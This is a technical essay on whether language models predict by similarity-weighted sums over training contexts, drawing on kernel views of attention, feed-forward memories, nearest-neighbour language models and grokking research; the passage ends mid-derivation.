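# Do large language models predict by analogy, as weighted sums over contexts?

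## What the claim says, and how a language model computes a prediction

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write answers by repeatedly drawing an item according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and predicting again. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how training produces such a program. The model starts out predicting no better than chance, and after each prediction, training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the error smaller on the same passage. People disagree about what kind of computation the trained model performs. One answer, which has no single author, is that the model predicts by analogy. On this view, it compares the text it is given with texts from its training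 and adds up what came next in them, weighted by similarity.

Given the prompt "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", a competent model gives "tea" a high probability. According to the analogy hypothesis, it does so because the training text contained similar passages. In an invented example, there are three: "He boiled some water and poured himself a cup of", followed by "tea"; "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", also followed by "tea"; and "The café on the corner sells a good cup of", followed by "coffee". If these passages get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 based on their similarity to the prompt, then "tea" receives a probability of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and "coffee" receives 0.2. A real training corpus would supply far more passages and weights. The prompt is the current context, each of the three passages is a training context, and the word that followed a passage is its continuation.

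Whether models work like this depends a good deal on what "context", "similar" and "analogy" mean, and defining those words requires some knowledge of how models compute predictions.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most now use the "decoder-only" variant, in which each position in the text can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

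The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", to use Millière's example. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that training sets along with the other weights. From there on the model keeps one running vector for every position in the text, and this running vector is the residual stream. Two kinds of component alter it. Attention heads move information from one position to another; feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. Both write by addition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one full layer, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

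$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads contribute and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward layer contributes. The components have no other means of affecting one another, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out as a formal proposition. The vector at the end is therefore the original token vector plus every contribution along the way. In GPT-3 that includes the output of 9,216 attention heads, 96 in each of 96 layers.

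To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one.

### Attention as a kernel average

An attention head multiplies the running vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position it can draw on (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add), divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax. The results are the weights with which it averages the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions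 at once:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a single query $q$ the same formula reads

$$\mathrm{out}(q) = \sum_i \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}\; v_i$$

Statisticians had an expression of this shape half a century earlier. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and independently Geoffrey Watson in the same year, dealt with the problem of estimating an unknown function at a new point $x_0$ from a sample of known inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$. Their estimate is an average of the known outputs in which the inputs most like the new one count most:

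$$\hat{y}(x_0) = \sum_i \frac{K(x_i, x_0)}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_0)}\; y_i$$

Here $K$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The two formulas coincide when the query replaces $x_0$, the keys replace the $x_i$, the values replace the $y_i$, and the kernel is the exponential of the scaled dot product. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) worked out this equivalence in *Transformer Dissection*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached it independently four years later, and in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) he credits them with what seems to be its first published statement.

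The three-token prompt "a cup of" is enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, each key has four entries, so the head divides each query-key dot product by √4 = 2. The example uses only one entry of each value vector. The starting numbers are made up; in a real model, training determines the matrices that produce them.

| Token | Dot product with the query at "of" | Score after dividing by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
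|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |
| cup | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 4 | 2.66 |
| of | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 11.11 | 1.000 | | 2.75 |

The head's average at the position of "of" is 2.75, close to the value of "cup" because "cup" has two thirds of the weight.

"Similarity" here means something closer to usefulness than to resemblance. The token "of" gives most of its weight to "cup", which it does not resemble in any ordinary way, and a head may link a verb to a subject many words back. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so the weight that one token gives another need not match the weight in the other direction. Strictly, a kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which lets it act as a dot product in some space. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the attention kernel satisfies neither requirement in general,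 and *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) contains a proof that attention can learn any kernel of the kind that violates both. The asymmetry may matter less in practice than the theory allows, since Tsai and colleagues got similar performance from symmetric kernels on translation and text prediction, though with the much smaller models of 2019.

### Why the whole model is not one large average

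The weights in a weighted average are never negative and add up to one, so the average always stays within the range of the values being averaged. The three values in the table run from 0 to 4, so no choice of scores could produce 5 or −1. A weighted sum with unrestricted weights can fall outside that range. For example, twice the value of "cup" minus the value of "a" is 7.

A head averages its values, and an output matrix then transforms the result, which may stretch it or reverse its sign. An attention layer is usually described as stacking the outputs of its heads and multiplying the stack by one matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to each head separately adding its own output to the residual stream. If two heads each add 2.75 to an entry that was 1, the entry becomes 6.5, which is larger than any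 of the values either head averaged. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and some feed-forward units delete what an earlier component wrote by adding its negative.

The difference also affects the probabilities. Suppose that "tea" and "coffee" are the only possible next words, and that one component puts the logit of "tea" 1 above that of "coffee" while another puts it 2 above. Alone, the first would give "tea" a probability of 73%, and the second 88%. Together they put it 3 above, which gives "tea" 95%, whereas any average of 73% and 88% would lie between them. A transformer can thus combine evidence from several places to give a word a higher probability than any one of them would alone.

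Feed-forward layers take the computation further from a single average. In the original design each one computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $b_1$ and $b_2$ learned vectors. The maximum replaces every negative entry with zero, and this one nonlinear step makes the order of operations matter. The even average of −2 and 4 is 1, and the maximum leaves it at 1. Take the maximum first and the two numbers become 0 and 4, whose average is 2. Alternating layers of averaging and feed-forward computation therefore do not collapse into one average over the tokens at the bottom.

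The averaging picture is most likely to hold for models made of attention alone, and Elhage and colleagues studied such models with one and two layers. They propose a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, which makes them literally a weighted sum. But in normal use the weights depend on the text, and from the second layer on they depend on vectors that earlier heads have changed.

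One layer is quite limited without this. In a one-layer model, once the attention weight is set, the effect of attending to a token depends only on that token. A single head that raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type. They compare one-layer models to look-up tables and two-layer models to a computer program running an algorithm. Their main example of such an algorithm is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. They found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

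### Two meanings of "context" and two of "analogy"

Everything that an attention head averages over comes from the prompt. When a model processes "a cup of", the keys and values belong to "a", "cup" and "of", not to any sentence in the training text. The hypothesis about the kettle was about passages in the training text. The mathematical fact about the prompt's tokens is not evidence for that conjecture about remembered passages, even though people use the word "context" for both and the kernel formula fits both.

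Shalizi keeps the two apart. His first sketch of what a language model does is the training-context procedure, in which the model looks back over the recent text, finds similar contexts in the training data, and draws the next word from a smoothed distribution of the words that followed them. He then lists the sketch's problems: models work on tokens rather than words, "similar" still lacks an operational meaning, and the system does not keep its training data. He puts the number of weights between a billion and a hundred billion, far too few to hold the corpus. He is still drawn to a comparison he attributes to the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik, in which prompting a model is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them.

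The storage objection rules out a literal search, but the model's weights might still compute roughly what a search would have returned. A straight line fitted by least squares keeps only a slope and an intercept, not the data points, yet each of its predictions equals a weighted sum of the observed outputs. Some of the weights in that sum are negative if the new input is far enough from the average input. It is harder to say whether a language model's predictions can be rewritten in a similar way, and whether doing so would be informative.

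"Analogy" is ambiguous too. It can mean analogy by similarity, which is handling a new case the way one handled the most similar known cases, as when a doctor recalls patients with similar symptoms. The kettle example relies on this sense. Psychologists more often mean relational analogy, which matches things by the roles they play in a structure. In *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), the rules for interpreting such an analogy depend on how a person's knowledge is structured, not on the particular content of the two domains. For example, Gentner compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet, because the electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun. The sun's heat and color do not carry over to the nucleus. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026)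 adopts this relational sense for neural networks and uses the same example, with the proton corresponding to the sun.

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) explains how a relational analogy yields predictions. If something is connected to the shared structure in the familiar domain but absent from the new one, it becomes a candidate inference about the new domain. For example, if attraction keeps the planets in orbit, perhaps some attraction holds the electron in the atom.

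The two senses are less distinct in human psychology than this suggests. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that people judge similarity and draw analogies by the same process, aligning structured representations. If they are right, the senses differ mainly in what matches. In ordinary similarity, both relations and surface features match, while in analogy, relations match but few features do. The distinction still matters for the claim about language models, because a kernel returns a single number for a pair of contexts and doesn't record which parts of the two correspond.

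### Three readings of the claim

With these distinctions in hand, "language models predict by analogy, as weighted sums over contexts" can mean at least three things.

On the *architectural reading*, the claim means that attention heads take weighted averages over the tokens of the prompt. This is true by construction, so it is also true of a transformer with random weights that produces gibberish, and would be true of one that a programmer had set up by hand to do long division. It therefore explains little, because an explanation of why a model answers "tea" has to mention something that distinguishes that model from these two.

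The *training-context reading* is the one at issue. It is a claim about the model's output: the prediction is close to a similarity-weighted sum of the continuations of training contexts. For a current context $c$, training contexts $c_i$ and their continuations $w_i$, the strict version is

$$p(w \mid c) \approx \sum_i \frac{K(c, c_i)}{\sum_j K(c, c_j)}\,[w_i = w]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the continuation was the token $w$ and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted average, and it has consequences. A token that never followed any training context with appreciable weight gets next to no probability, however sensible it would be. A looser version allows negative weights. It escapes that restriction, but its results may fall below zero or above one, so it has to apply to logits or some other score instead of to probabilities directly.

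Either version of the claim can be tested only if we specify the similarity measure, or kernel, before looking at the model's prediction. Otherwise we can choose weights that reproduce any prediction exactly. For each token, we give the training contexts it followed weights that add up to the model's probability for that token. If the model gives "tea" 90%, for example, the contexts followed by "tea" get a total weight of 0.9. This works as long as every token with a nonzero probability followed some context in training.

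Candidates for such a kernel differ in how much they assume. Counting shared words assumes almost nothing and will surely fit badly. Comparing the vectors that the model itself computes for two contexts should fit far better, but then most of the computation goes into producing the vectors, and the final sum may be only a small part of how the model predicts. The path kernel, which comes from a theorem about gradient descent, depends on the model's entire course of training. Defenders of the training-context reading need to say which kernel they mean and how close the fit has to be.

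On the *relational reading*, the model matches roles. Suppose the training text included "He lit the grill and made a plate of", with the continuation "burgers". The passage shares little vocabulary with the kettle prompt beyond "and made a … of", but the grill corresponds to the kettle, the plate to the cup, and the burgers to whatever one makes with a kettle and serves in a cup. A kernel might give the passage a high weight because of this likeness. The weighted sum would then add to the probability of "burgers", the word that followed. For relational analogy, the model must also translate the old continuation into its counterpart in the new situation. It could then use the grill passage to predict "tea" without making "burgers" any more likely.

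## The view that predictions are weighted sums over remembered contexts

The training-context reading has a close relative in psychology that is older than language models. According to exemplar models of categorisation, someone who learns what dogs are does not derive a definition or form a picture of the average dog. They remember individual dogs, and they judge a new animal by how much it resembles those dogs and how much it resembles the other animals they remember. In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Nosofsky put this idea into a formula, the Generalized Context Model. The probability that a person puts an item $x$ in category $A$ is the summed similarity of $x$ to the remembered members of $A$, divided by its summed similarity to the remembered members of all categories:

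$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} s(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j} s(x, x_j)}$$

Suppose someone remembers two dogs and two cats. A new animal has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the dogs and 0.4 and 0.2 to the cats. The probability of "dog" is then 1.4 divided by 2.0, or 70%.

The formula applies to text if we treat each possible next token as a category whose members are the training contexts it followed. For example, every training context followed by "tea" is an exemplar of "tea". Replacing $s$ with the kernel $K$ then gives the strict version of the training-context reading.

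Such a model can appear to follow rules, which is part of its appeal. If nearly all the remembered verbs that resemble a new verb form their past tense in "-ed", the sum predicts "-ed" about as strongly as a rule would. Regular behaviour alone therefore does not show that a model uses a rule. Researchers have used the Generalized Context Model to predict how GPT-J, an open language model, forms new nouns.

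### Feed-forward layers as a memory

A transformer does not keep its training texts, so defenders of the view have to say where the exemplars are. The usual candidate is the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the output of such a layer as a sum. Without the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, it is

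$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i)\; v_i$$

where the key $k_i$ is a column of the matrix $W_1$ and the value $v_i$ is the matching row of $W_2$. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. Unlike the keys and values of an attention head, which come from the prompt, these are weights that training has fixed, so they can carry information about the training text.

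The rewriting is algebra and holds even for random weights, so Geva and colleagues also examined what the keys of a trained model respond to. They took a 16-layer model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key, they gave graduate students the 25 training passages that matched it best, and the students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in the thirteenth layer to text that breaks off inside a time range, and one in the sixteenth to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers generally matched wording, while keys in the upper layers matched topics.

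The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the token that followed the key's best-matching training passage. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, several thousand times the 0.0004% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the upper values are related to continuations, but matches are too rare to be good evidence that each value stores one.

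A typical prompt activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differs from the top token of every pair. A weighted sum can produce this result because a token that ranks second in many pairs may come first in the total. One pair can also cancel what another contributes, since the sum is not an average.

The keys are not exemplars either. The model was trained on roughly 1,600 tokens per key, so each key has to serve many passages. The 25 best matches may also make a key look more selective than it is. If a typical prompt activates 10% to 50% of the pairs in a layer, then the average pair is active on 10% to 50% of prompts, far more than could fit a pattern as narrow as "ends in 'substitutes'".

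Feed-forward layers therefore offer a way for a model to respond to similarity with its training text without storing that text. But what they store seems to be patterns shared by many passages, and exemplar theorists deny that people need such abstractions. Researchers still use the formula. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains the same sum and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it. (Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that split a model's internal vectors into more readable parts.)

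### Adding an explicit lookup

A more direct test is to build the memory and see whether it helps. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer once over its own training text. At each of the 103 million positions they stored the vector that the model computed for the context, together with the token that came next. Given a new prompt, their system finds the 1,024 stored contexts with the nearest vectors and weights their continuations by closeness:

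$$p_{\text{lookup}}(w \mid c) \propto \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(c_i,\, c)}\,[w_i = w]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbours and $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors. This is the strict version of the training-context reading, with a kernel taken from the model itself. The system then mixes the result with the transformer's ordinary prediction:

$$p(w \mid c) = \lambda\, p_{\text{lookup}}(w \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(w \mid c)$$

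On Wikipedia text, the best mixture gave the lookup a weight of 0.25 and lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although the lookup used only text the model had already trained on. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the words that actually come next. A model that always split its probability evenly among 18 words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 18.

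Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that recognising similar contexts is easier for a model than predicting the next word. For example, anyone who speaks English can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to the same words, even without knowing any of his books. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a lookup over 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The similarity measure has to be learned, though. When they replaced the lookup with a model that counts exact word sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2.

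This is good evidence that a similarity-weighted sum over training contexts gives useful predictions. But it is also some evidence that an ordinary transformer doesn't compute that sum, because mixing the two predictions would change nothing if they were already equal. The lookup helped most with names, facts and near copies of training sentences, so the transformer's own predictions fall furthest short of the lookup's in those cases.

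Some of the improvement may not come from remembered examples. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining predictions from two of the model's internal vectors, one from the attention layer and one from the feed-forward layer, recovers 55% of the gain without retrieval. It also found that an approximate search for neighbours generalises better than an exact one, which is odd if the benefit comes from finding the most similar examples. The paper tentatively suggests that the imprecision discourages overfitting.

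### Rebuilding a small transformer's predictions

Pather (2024), in *Beyond Self-Attention*, tried to reconstruct a transformer's predictions from its training text, which neither of these lines of work does. The transformer has about 10 million weights and six blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. He trained it on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, with each character as a token. He proposes that each block associates a prompt with a class of strings from the training text, that the block's output encodes what followed those strings, and that the model adds up the blocks' contributions.

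The reconstruction works as follows:

1. Take a ten-character prompt, run it through the model and record the output of the feed-forward layer in each block, a vector with 384 entries.
2. Do the same for all 858,923 distinct ten-character strings in the training text.
3. For each block, keep the strings whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the prompt's. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction. The cut-off differs by block and lies between 0.76 and 0.95.
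4. Count which characters followed those strings in the training text.
5. Multiply each block's counts by a weight for that block, add them up and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.

For the prompt "And only l", the first block yields 94 strings, all ending in "y l", among them "all they l", "ur Henry l" and "I dearly l". Here the counts from that block alone come close to the model's prediction, and the other blocks add nothing useful:

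| Next character | Model | Reconstruction, first block only | Reconstruction, all six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.363 |
| o | 0.204 | 0.250 | 0.265 |
| a | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| e | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.147 |

They are essential for predicting the letter after "hing tremb". The model gives "l", as in "tremble", a probability of 99.9%. Strings that match in the first block give "e" 54% and "l" only 34%, while the full reconstruction gives "l" 99.7%.

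Pather ran the procedure on 20,000 prompts and compared the results with the model's predictions by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The average distance was 0.17. He also trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting points, and the new models differed from the original by about 0.11 on average. The reconstruction is therefore nearly as close to the model as a retrained copy is. However, it can fail completely on individual prompts, with a worst distance of 0.9994.

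Pather tuned six cut-offs and six block weights by hand. Twelve numbers are far too few to fit 20,000 distributions individually, so he did not choose weights to reproduce each prediction. A more serious problem is that the prompts come from the same text as the strings, so every prompt can match itself, and "And only l" is one of its own 94 neighbours. The model also predicted its training text much better than new text, with a loss (the error that training reduces) of 0.93 on training text and 1.51 on text held back from training. Prompts from outside the training text might give a worse match.

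A deeper difficulty is that a rule-based model might pass much the same test. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which tokens occur. So if we collect the training strings for which a well-trained model makes similar predictions, the tokens that followed those strings will on average resemble the predictions, however the model arrived at them. The feed-forward outputs of the later blocks are probably already close to predictions, and these blocks dominate the reconstruction. The fifth block's counts get a weight of 6 and the fourth's a weight of 1.5, while no other block gets more than 0.1. The objection is weaker for the first block, where the matching strings share their last letters, but the first block alone is not enough for prompts like "hing tremb".

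The reconstruction also leaves out the direct contributions of attention. Pather justifies this by removing one contribution at a time from the running vector. Removing the first block's feed-forward output changed the model's predictions by an average distance of 0.70, compared with 0.11 for its attention output, and the feed-forward output also mattered more in every later block. But the feed-forward layers still received the information attention had gathered. By Pather's account, attention picks out the patterns that determine which training strings count as similar. Selecting those patterns may be most of what the model does to predict, and the reconstruction takes that selection directly from the model.

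To examine the mechanism, Pather checked whether the feed-forward outputs point towards the characters that the reconstruction predicts. Under his lenient criterion, the characters holding 90% of the reconstruction's probability had to rank in the top half of the 65 characters by how well they matched the output's direction. About 50% of prompts met this criterion in the first block and 82% in the last, compared with the 16% to 21% expected by chance. He considers it well established that the predictions are similar, but less clear that the mechanism is.

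One of his incidental findings counts against the idea that models remember individual contexts. He had expected strings with more similar vectors to improve the reconstruction, but they made it worse. His explanation is that some blocks map prompts to broad classes of strings. If so, the relevant unit is the class rather than the individual string, as it was for the keys that Geva and colleagues examined.

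### What the weights contain early in training

The idea that weights summarise continuations has firmer support at the very start of training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed transformers that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers. They proved that, for a limited number of steps from a very small random start, the weights stay close to combinations of three tables of statistics from the training text:

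- The *bigram mapping* records which token directly follows which. In a collection of simple stories, "red" is linked to "car", "balloon" and "truck".
- The *interchangeability mapping* records which tokens tend to come after the same tokens. It links "happy" to "sad" and "excited".
- The *context mapping* records which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text before a given token. It links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

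The first training step shows where these tables come from. If all weights are zero, the model gives every token the same probability. The step then corrects the scores by the difference between what followed each token and that even spread. Written out over the $n$ positions in the training text, the new logit of token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}(w \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} [\,c_i \text{ and } c \text{ end in the same token}\,]\left([w_i = w] - \frac{1}{|V|}\right)$$

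where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is a weighted sum over training contexts, exactly as the looser version of the claim requires. The kernel is very crude, however. It is 1 if two contexts end in the same token and 0 otherwise.

Later steps make the sum less crude. Attention begins to use the context mapping, so "pond" earlier in a prompt raises the score of "fish". Because of the interchangeability mapping, "pond" also raises the scores of words that tend to follow the same words as "fish". This is analogy by similarity between words, and the model learns it from the text without storing any passage.

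Im and colleagues compared these predictions with the weights of a three-layer model trained on the stories. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the training data. With a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 at the end, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Removing the predicted component from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, higher than before training. Removing it from the attention weights, which decide how much each earlier token counts, raised the loss by at most about 0.01. So at this stage the model relies on stored word statistics but gains almost nothing from the part of its attention weights that the theorem describes.

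The theory also fitted Pythia-1.4B, an open model with feed-forward layers and published checkpoints, but Im and colleagues tested only its first 512 training steps, well under 1% of the total. The match was strong at first but then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Even where the match holds, the tables pool every occurrence of a token, so they record that "cup" often comes before "of" but not which passages the words appeared in. The result therefore proves a version of the claim for a model that has barely begun to learn, with single tokens in place of remembered contexts.

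### Context-directed extrapolation

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) make a broader claim about trained models in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that models extrapolate from "priors", the expectations acquired from their training data, and that the prompt determines which priors apply. They call this context-directed extrapolation and present it as a middle position between the view that models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and the view that models have developed advanced humanlike reasoning.

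Their main example against the parrot view is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12. The token that most often follows "8 + 3 =" is surely 11, so the model must have picked up the modified addition from the two examples. This refutes a parrot that looks only at the last few characters, but not one that looks at the whole prompt, because 12 may well be the most likely continuation after those two examples. The weighted-sum view can also explain the completion, but only if its kernel ranks training contexts with a similar *pattern* of answers above the many contexts that contain "8 + 3 =", and if contexts whose answer happened to be 12 dominate among them.

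Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue against advanced reasoning in language models by citing failures on tasks whose structure is familiar but whose wording is not. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved about 36% of a set of block-stacking problems. When unrelated words replaced the usual terms, it solved 0% without a worked example and 2% with one. They also cite evidence that models complete repeated patterns of random tokens less reliably if the tokens were rare in training. Both results suggest that models depend on what was common in their training text. We would expect such a large effect of wording if surface similarity drove the answers, but also if the model had learned a procedure that worked only with the usual terms.

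The position is weaker than the training-context reading in two respects. First, it includes no formula or measure of similarity, so it cannot be used to predict how much any passage counts. Second, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues count very different theories as support because they all rely on training data, including the theory that models infer which kind of task or document produced the prompt. The researchers also use "extrapolation" in its mathematical sense, for estimates outside the range of the known data, which a weighted average cannot produce. Someone could therefore hold their position and reject the strict version of the claim.

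### What the view predicts

Every serious account of language models allows that training data matter, but the weighted-sum view also ties each prediction to particular passages, weighted by their similarity to the prompt. If the training text in the kettle example had lacked the passage with weight 0.3, only 0.5 for "tea" and 0.2 for "coffee" would remain, and the probability of "tea" should drop from 80% to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If the café passage had occurred four times instead of once, the probability of "coffee" should rise from 20% to 0.8/1.6, or 50%. These figures assume that the kernel stays the same, but a model retrained on altered text would also learn a slightly different kernel, so a real test would have to allow for that.

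The view also predicts that a model can treat two new words differently even when the same rule covers both. Suppose one resembles many remembered words that follow the rule, and the other resembles several exceptions. A model that summed over exemplars would be less confident about the second word, while a model that had learned to apply the rule as a procedure, without using particular exemplars, would treat the two alike.

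The two kinds of model should also make different errors. Given 38 + 47, a model that had learned to add column by column but failed to carry the one would answer 75. A model that relied on the most similar sums in its training text might answer 84, because 38 + 46 = 84 appeared there often.

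## The rival views: relational mapping, learned procedures and inference about hidden causes

According to the learned-procedures view, models don't use analogy at all, at least for arithmetic. A model that adds column by column and fails to carry, for example, makes a mistake that no remembered addition problem explains. The other two rivals are closer to the weighted-sum view. Under relational mapping, the model still predicts by analogy, but it does so by matching roles. Under inference about hidden causes, the model still computes a weighted sum, but it adds up guesses about where the text came from.

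### Matching roles

Take the prompt "Anna sold the boat to Ben. The boat now belongs to". The next word should be "Ben". Suppose the training text contains two passages that might help:

- "Ben sold the boat to Anna. The boat now belongs to", followed by "Anna"
- "The museum sold the vase to a dealer. The vase now belongs to", followed by "the dealer"

The boat passage consists of exactly the same words as the prompt, so a kernel that measures surface resemblance ranks it far above the vase passage. The boat passage then raises the probability of the wrong name. The vase passage has the right structure, but unless the model replaces the dealer with his counterpart, Ben, it only raises the probability of its own continuation, "the dealer", just as the grill passage only raises the probability of "burgers".

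On the relational view, therefore, one similarity score per pair of contexts is not enough, and the predicted word doesn't have to come from the continuation of a similar passage. The case for this view gets stronger as the names get rarer, because no remembered sale supplies the answer if the buyer's name hardly occurs in the training text.

A defender of weighted sums could reply that this describes the continuations too literally. If we record the continuation of the vase passage as the role "the buyer", then thousands of remembered sales can add weight to "the buyer", and an attention head can copy the buyer's name from the prompt. This would work, but it accepts most of the objection, because something has to identify the buyer in each passage before the weights are added. Experiments on relational analogy, and on attention heads that seem to track roles instead of words, help test whether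 trained models do this. The argument alone shows only that surface similarity would not be enough.

### Addition on a circle

A learned procedure is a computation in the weights that gets the answer from the structure of the input without using particular exemplars. The best-understood example is a very small network, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

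By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does this:

1. The token vectors place each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and its vector contains the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two numbers into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, the identity for the cosine is
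$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. The network does this for five frequencies and adds up the results, each with its own weight $\alpha_k$:
$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

With $k = 1$, 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 20 is 20/113. Their sum, 120/113 of a turn, ends at the same point as 7/113, so subtracting 113 takes no extra step. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the wrong answer 8 would then score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, 7. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

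The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and interventions support it. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the logits except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions for those frequencies from the feed-forward output, the network did worse than guessing.

During the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised them and failed on the rest. To see when this procedure developed, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at different stages and measured the error on the training pairs. Memorised answers do not depend on a few particular frequencies, so at first the deletion did little harm. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it raised the error more and more, which showed that the procedure was replacing the memorised answers while the network still failed on unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen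 pairs rose sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of its memorised answers. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". It depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or some similar constraint, because the circle method needs smaller weights than the memorised table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* adds that in networks that grok, complexity first rises and then falls just as they begin to generalise.

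Even so, we can rewrite the finished network as a weighted sum over training examples. Give each training pair $(a', b')$ the weight

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-a'-b')\big)$$

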